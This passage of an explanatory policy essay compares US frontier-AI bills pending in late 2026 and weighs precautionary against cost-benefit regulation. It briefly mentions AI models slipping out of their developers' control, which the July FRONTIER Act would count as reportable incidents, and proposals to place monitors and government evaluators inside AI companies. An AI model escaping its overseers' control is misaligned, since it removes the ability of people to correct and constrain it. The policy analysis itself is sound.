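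Under a stricter version, called maximin, a government should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A weak rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.96% leaves the worst outcome unchanged, so by this standard it is no better than having no rule. Only a rule that eliminated the possibility of catastrophe would be better.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution can forbid every option, because regulation has dangerous worst cases too. A worldwide halt to AI development might require surveillance that a dictator could exploit, and might delay a vaccine needed in a pandemic. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies that maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, is reasonable only when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could face unacceptable outcomes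 under the other options. AI may meet the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, since many people care a great deal about curing diseases and escaping poverty.

In practice, precaution usually means deciding who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Pre-market approval is precautionary in this sense because the company has to wait. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, weighed risks against benefits instead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), outside evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 trillion loss would pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion, but a precautionary test might reject it.

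### The choice before Congress in December 2026

Congress has three main bills on frontier AI and a separate proposal to ban superintelligence, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three bills on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

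| Proposal | Strongest power | Who would check models | Capacity it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | A regulator that oversees private evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse permission to release a model | Independent verification organisations | A licensing office |
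| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Block a model, set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | A regulator with its own permanent testers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbid superintelligence permanently | A new government department | A Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, when he and Trahan introduced it in July. In that version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and breaking the ordinary rules $1 million. A developer could challenge an order at a hearing where the secretary had to justify it. These provisions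 would have supplied much of the process missing when the government used export controls against Anthropic in June. But they would also have limited federal officials' power, because officials would have had no other way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

The July version would also have given officials better information than SB 53 does. It would have counted losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

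The regulator was the weakest part of the July version. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions created the official who would run the whole system. That official would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts, but the July version contained neither. Companies might have feared the fines, but the regulator would have had few people to find violations. The official could also raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it, so as training became more efficient, dangerous models could fall outside the law.

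Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. It no longer prevents states from passing stronger laws. This makes the bill less likely to do harm if it turns out to be weak, but may also make it harder to pass, since freedom from state laws is what the industry most wants from Congress.

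Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its licensing system would put the burden on companies, as the FDA's does, and would turn the Trump administration's informal approvals into law. Private organisations would do the testing, so the system's success would depend on whether they could afford to fail a client's model. Schiff had earlier written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

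The SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing this with government staff. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, covering months that the other instruments tend to miss. CAISI could require a company to limit how quickly its models improve and to keep people meaningfully involved in its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people.

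All this would need far more staff than CAISI has. If the agency kept ten evaluators at each of six companies, it would need 60 people for that alone, plus others to write standards, investigate incidents and defend its decisions in court. At CAISI's current budget, the strongest of the three bills could give the agency powers it lacks the staff to use.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only after 18 months, partly because the government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, which would offer some protection in the meantime, but officials would have to decide what was too dangerous without standards to guide them.

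The proposed ban goes furthest. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, forbid systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a department to police the industry. The magazine Reason argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use, a wording problem that the LessWrong participants had discussed four years earlier. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI. A US ban would meet only part of MIRI's demand because it would not bind other countries, but a country that had stopped its own companies could more credibly ask others to do the same.

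The three bills need not be alternatives to one another. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, is still asking for comments on its text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). His co-sponsor Celeste Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, so a strong bill will have a better chance of passing, but the president could still veto it.

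That makes accepting a weak law now more harmful if it would prevent a stronger one next year. Paying for evaluators doesn't carry the same risk, because they would be useful under any of these bills. Before agreeing on standards, Congress could fund CAISI and give it a legal right to test models.
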